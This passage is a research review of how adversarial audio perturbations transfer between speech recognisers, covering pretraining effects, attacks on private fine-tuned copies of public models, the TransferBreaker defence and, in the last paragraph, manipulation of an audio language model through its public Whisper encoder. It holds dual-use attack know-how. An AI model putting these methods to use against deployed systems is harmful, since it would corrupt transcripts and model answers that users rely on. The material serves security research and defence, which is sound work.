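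## Pretrained models and attacks transferred from public copies

Targeted perturbations computed on another model almost always failed against older recognisers. In 2022, they often made pretrained recognisers output half or more of the words the attacker chose. By 2026, untargeted perturbations computed on public models were ruining the transcripts of recognisers fine-tuned from those models. Adversarial training reduces that damage considerably, especially when the perturbations used in training are also computed on the public model.

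### Why older recognisers rarely shared weaknesses

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* that targeted perturbations did not transfer even between recognisers with the same architecture, settings, training data and random seed. Training on graphics cards introduces some randomness even when the seed is fixed, so two such recognisers still end up with different decision boundaries. An attacker would have to predict that randomness to make a targeted perturbation built on one recogniser work on the other.

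Transfer also depended on the design of the recognisers. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: input type, the use of MFCCs, the use of recurrent networks, output type, vocabulary size and sequence length.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), by contrast, took ten commands that fooled DeepSpeech and found that five also worked on other recognisers, at a moderate noise level. The paper suggests that earlier attacks had fitted their perturbations too closely to DeepSpeech. But the test used only ten commands, and some of the other recognisers were just different versions of DeepSpeech.

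*SoK* also discusses an exception, CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. It transferred from a recogniser built with the open toolkit Kaldi to a product of the Chinese company iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues guessed that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model, and warned that attacks might transfer between a public model and its fine-tuned copies. Few companies fine-tuned public recognisers at the time, but the practice soon became common.

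### First signs in wav2vec 2.0

In March 2022, Olivier and Raj computed perturbations on one recogniser and used them against another. The table shows the WER under untargeted PGD at 25 dB and the target WER under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A lower target WER means a more successful attack.

| Computed on | Used against | WER, PGD | Target WER, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 121% | 86% |
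| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

The two LSTM recognisers in the first row share an encoder, yet the targeted attack mostly failed to transfer between them. It transferred much better between the two wav2vec 2.0 base recognisers, both fine-tuned from the same public network on different amounts of transcribed speech. Shared weights can't fully explain the transfer, because the attack also partly transferred from the large network to the base network, although the two began from different weights. It barely transferred from base to large.

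Olivier and Raj also attacked the features of the public base network before fine-tuning, much as Wu and colleagues did in 2021. At 20 dB, the perturbations raised WER to 82% and 96% on the two recognisers derived from that network. WER was 10% on wav2vec 2.0 large and between 8% and 23% on the four recognisers without pretraining.

### A stronger attack on more recognisers

In September 2022, Olivier and Raj published a much larger test with Hadi Abdullah, the lead author of the studies that found so little transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* used 85 short LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different LibriSpeech sentence of similar length as its target.

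The attack minimised the summed loss of two public recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 large and HuBERT large, so that the perturbation could not depend on peculiarities of just one. It ran for 10,000 steps and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third public model, Data2Vec base. It also left dropout on, so random parts of the network were switched off at each step. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the model it was computed on but no longer transferred to others.

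The perturbations averaged 30 dB, at the edge of Olivier and Raj's range for imperceptible noise. The table shows the results for recognisers that weren't used to compute the perturbations. "Targeted success" is one minus the target WER, so 81% means that the recogniser output about four in five of the attacker's words correctly, not that 81% of the recordings produced the whole sentence.

| Recogniser | Speech used for pretraining | Targeted success | WER (capped at 100%) |
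|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 81% | 100% |
| Data2Vec large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | LibriSpeech | 56% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | LibriSpeech | 54% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | LibriSpeech | 51% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT base | LibriSpeech | 50% | 100% |
| WavLM base | Audiobooks and two other collections | 22% | 100% |
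| wav2vec 2.0 large | Common Voice | 20% | 100% |
| M-CTC large | None | 8% | 76% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7% | 63% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6% | 91% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 6% | 86% |

The 6% to 8% success in the last four rows is probably little more than chance, since two English sentences often share a few common words. With louder perturbations, at 22 dB, success on these four recognisers fell to between 1% and 4%, while on the pretrained ones it mostly rose, reaching 96% for HuBERT XLarge. The attack still heavily damaged the true transcript on every recogniser in the table, so lack of pretraining did much more to prevent the attacker from choosing a new transcript than to preserve the correct one.

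The researchers note that the six most vulnerable recognisers had been trained on the same kind of speech as the attacked models. Different pretraining data may explain why the attacks were less successful against the Common Voice model, but it explains WavLM's result less well, because WavLM's pretraining included the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks. WavLM also learns to handle noisy speech during pretraining, which might have helped it resist the attacks.

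Some of the attacks' success came from language models that corrected the recognisers' output. Without them, targeted success on the six most vulnerable recognisers was between 40% and 64%. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so a language model that corrects small mistakes in transcripts of real speech also corrects them in the attacker's sentence. For HuBERT XLarge, adding a language model lowered clean WER from 2.0% to 1.8% and raised targeted success from 64% to 81%.

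### Varying only the pretraining

The recognisers in that table differ in many ways besides pretraining. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers compared wav2vec 2.0 networks pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, on 960 hours or not at all. They used a weaker attack of 1,000 steps, computed on a single model, and scored it by characters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20% on this measure.

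| Computed on | Used against | Success, by character |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained differently | 25% to 47% |
| Pretrained | Not pretrained | 7% to 11% |
| Not pretrained | Pretrained | 2% to 4% |
| Not pretrained | Not pretrained, other size | 19% to 23% |

The first two rows include only attacks computed on networks fine-tuned with all 960 hours of transcripts. Perturbations transferred only when both networks had been pretrained.

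However, the networks without pretraining were poor recognisers, with clean WERs of 9.1% and 11.3%. A published version of the large one had reached 3.0%. To check whether low accuracy explained the result, the researchers added pretrained networks fine-tuned on only ten hours or one hour of transcripts, which had WERs of 11.1% and 24.5%. Attacks computed on the large pretrained networks still scored 37% to 43% against these two, so low accuracy doesn't protect a recogniser. Perturbations computed on the one-hour network scored only 3% to 8% against the large pretrained ones, which shows that an inaccurate recogniser is a bad source of attacks.

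Attacks computed on the networks without pretraining may have failed partly because those networks were inaccurate, so this experiment can't support the paper's claim that pretraining is necessary in both models for attacks to transfer. It gives better evidence that pretraining makes a recogniser more vulnerable to attacks computed on other networks, because among the inaccurate networks only the pretrained ones were vulnerable.

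The word-level scores were also far lower than in the main test. Between differently pretrained wav2vec 2.0 networks, the weaker, shorter attack produced at most 12% of the target words, and sometimes none. Pretraining made transfer possible, but reaching 50% to 81% also required long optimisation on several well-chosen models. HuBERT large was the best single source model. The shorter attack, computed on HuBERT large alone, produced 39% of the target words on the wav2vec 2.0 large network pretrained on 60,000 hours and 55% on HuBERT XLarge.

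### The explanation by shared features

*Watch What You Pretrain For* attributes the pattern to how much two networks' features overlap. Speech is redundant enough that people can follow it with most frequencies filtered out. A network trained only to transcribe can therefore rely on one set of cues, and a second network may rely on others. Self-supervised pretraining requires a network to predict missing parts of the sound itself, so it has to learn many more of the cues. Two networks that have learned most of the cues will share more of them, so a perturbation that manipulates those cues in one network will more often work on the other.

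Making a model output a chosen sentence should require more overlap than causing a simple error, because the sentence depends on many cues. A vocabulary of 170,000 words allows about 10²⁶ five-word sequences, whereas a ten-class image network has only ten possible labels. Two small experiments support this part of the argument.

In the image experiment, the attacker tried to control the order of the network's top k labels instead of only the first label. With one label, the attack transferred to another network over 30% of the time. As k grew, the transfer rate fell towards 10%, which is chance level, though the attack still succeeded over 95% of the time on the original network.

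The speech experiment used an easier target, adding the word "But" to the start of each transcript. The researchers trained five small Conformers without any pretraining, varying only the random seed, and the attack transferred in 18% of cases on average. They compare this with the 0% that earlier work found for whole sentences, but that work used DeepSpeech-type networks. Trying whole sentences on the same five Conformers would have made a fairer comparison.

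Neither experiment measures whether pretrained networks really share more features. The researchers acknowledge this and offer that step as a hypothesis.

### Easier from outside, harder from inside

Pretraining looked mildly helpful against direct attacks, both in *Speech Robust Bench* and in the size of the perturbations that Olivier and Raj needed. The transfer results suggest the opposite, but both findings can hold, because pretraining may make a model slightly harder to attack for someone who has its weights and much easier for someone who doesn't.

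Which effect matters more depends on whether the weights are public. If they are, an attacker has no reason to transfer an attack from another model, and pretraining only makes the attack slightly harder. If a company keeps them secret, that secrecy used to be a reasonable defence against targeted attacks, but pretraining weakens it. The 2022 tests fed digital files directly into the recogniser, so they don't show how well such perturbations would transfer when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

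### Fine-tuned copies of public models

*TransferBreaker* studies the case that Abdullah, Warren and colleagues warned about, in which an organisation fine-tunes a public recogniser and keeps the fine-tuned copy private. The attacker has only the public original and sends no queries to the private copy. Across four recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), untargeted perturbations at 27 dB raised the average WER of ordinarily fine-tuned copies from 16.4% to 92.6%.

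Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech lowered WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%. Two of the four recognisers were versions of Whisper, which was trained on transcribed speech, so a shared pretrained model is enough for this kind of transfer, even without self-supervision.

The paper's defence has three parts. The simplest is to compute the training perturbations on the frozen public model, as the attacker would. For small perturbations, the difference from standard adversarial fine-tuning is easy to write down. If gᵢ is the gradient of the private recogniser's loss for sample i, and bᵢ is the public model's, the two methods minimise approximately

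- standard: L + ε · Σ |gᵢ|
- public model: L + ε · Σ gᵢ · sign(bᵢ)

If the private model's gradients at two waveform samples are 2 and −3, and the public model's are both positive, the worst perturbation raises the private loss by 5ε, while the one computed on the public model lowers it by ε. Training on the public model's perturbations would therefore not expose this weakness. The task would be easier to learn, but the recogniser would remain vulnerable to anyone who finds the worst perturbation.

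The second part addresses this weakness with perturbations based on a mixture of both gradients. The private recogniser's share of the mixture grows from 5% at the first of ten steps to 50% at the last. Each batch receives either a mixed perturbation or one from the public model alone, chosen by coin toss.

The third part keeps the encoder's output for attacked speech close to the public model's output for clean speech. The full loss is

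L(x) + 4 · L(x + δ) + 2.5 · (mean squared difference between h(x + δ) and h₀(x))

where h is the private encoder and h₀ the public one.

Over all 12 combinations of recogniser and language, this lowered WER under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. It also harmed ordinary transcription less, with a clean WER of 18.9% compared with 20.3%. Several other attacks, including some designed to transfer well, raised WER by at most four points more.

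An attacker who knows the defence can make more effective attacks by training an imitation of the private recogniser, using the same public model and method but different recordings. The table averages results over six combinations, in Polish and Portuguese, for which the paper tested this attack.

| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | Attack from public model | Attack from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
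| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Public-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Full method | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training on public-model perturbations alone gave the best protection against the expected attack from the public model and the worst against the imitation attack, as the two-sample example would suggest. The full method did one point worse against the public-model attack but almost 14 points better against the imitation attack. Under the imitation attack, it did only two points better than standard adversarial fine-tuning, a difference too small to establish from single training runs.

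When the attacks were built on an imitation trained on the private recogniser's own recordings, WER rose by another four or five points but stayed about eight or nine points below that of a direct attack. Keeping the recogniser private therefore still gives some protection, even against a very well-informed attacker. All these attacks were untargeted, so it is unknown how well the method would stop targeted attacks like those of 2022, which aimed to make the recogniser output chosen sentences.

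### Between CTC recognisers and Whisper

Transfer is limited when two recognisers have different designs and don't come from the same pretrained model. *Hearing the Unspoken* attacks speech while someone is still talking, so the attacker has to produce the noise before hearing the words it will cover. A recogniser transcribes the first few seconds, a language model predicts how the sentence continues, and a small network uses the sound and the text to generate three seconds of noise at 20 dB.

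On wav2vec 2.0 large, the model used to train the noise generator, WER rose from 2% to as much as 36%. The 36% figure is for zero delay, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce the noise. With delays of half a second or a second, WER was between 11% and 21%. It is also unclear how much the prediction contributes. When the generator used the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words instead of a prediction, the highest WER at zero delay fell to 24%, so the attack's strength evidently did not come from accurate prediction.

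The noise transferred moderately well between pretrained CTC recognisers. Averaged over 12 timings, generators trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from 2% to 11.3%, and generators trained on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to 8.4%. They had almost no effect on Whisper small, whose clean WER was about 4%. The attack trained on wav2vec 2.0 added 0.3 points on average, and a single fixed noise added 0.5, although it did transfer to HuBERT.

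Whisper differs from the other two in its spectrogram input, its decoder and its training, and it can use the clean speech on either side of the noise. The paper doesn't establish which of these protected it. Whisper can still be vulnerable to transferred attacks. In *TransferBreaker*, perturbations from public Whisper models badly damaged the fine-tuned copies. The feature-vocoder attack described earlier also transferred between the two designs, from Whisper small to CTC recognisers.

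Systems that do more than transcribe can also inherit vulnerabilities from public models. Many audio language models, which answer spoken questions, attach a private language model to a public speech encoder. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) found that access to the encoder was enough to manipulate one such model, Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper's encoder.
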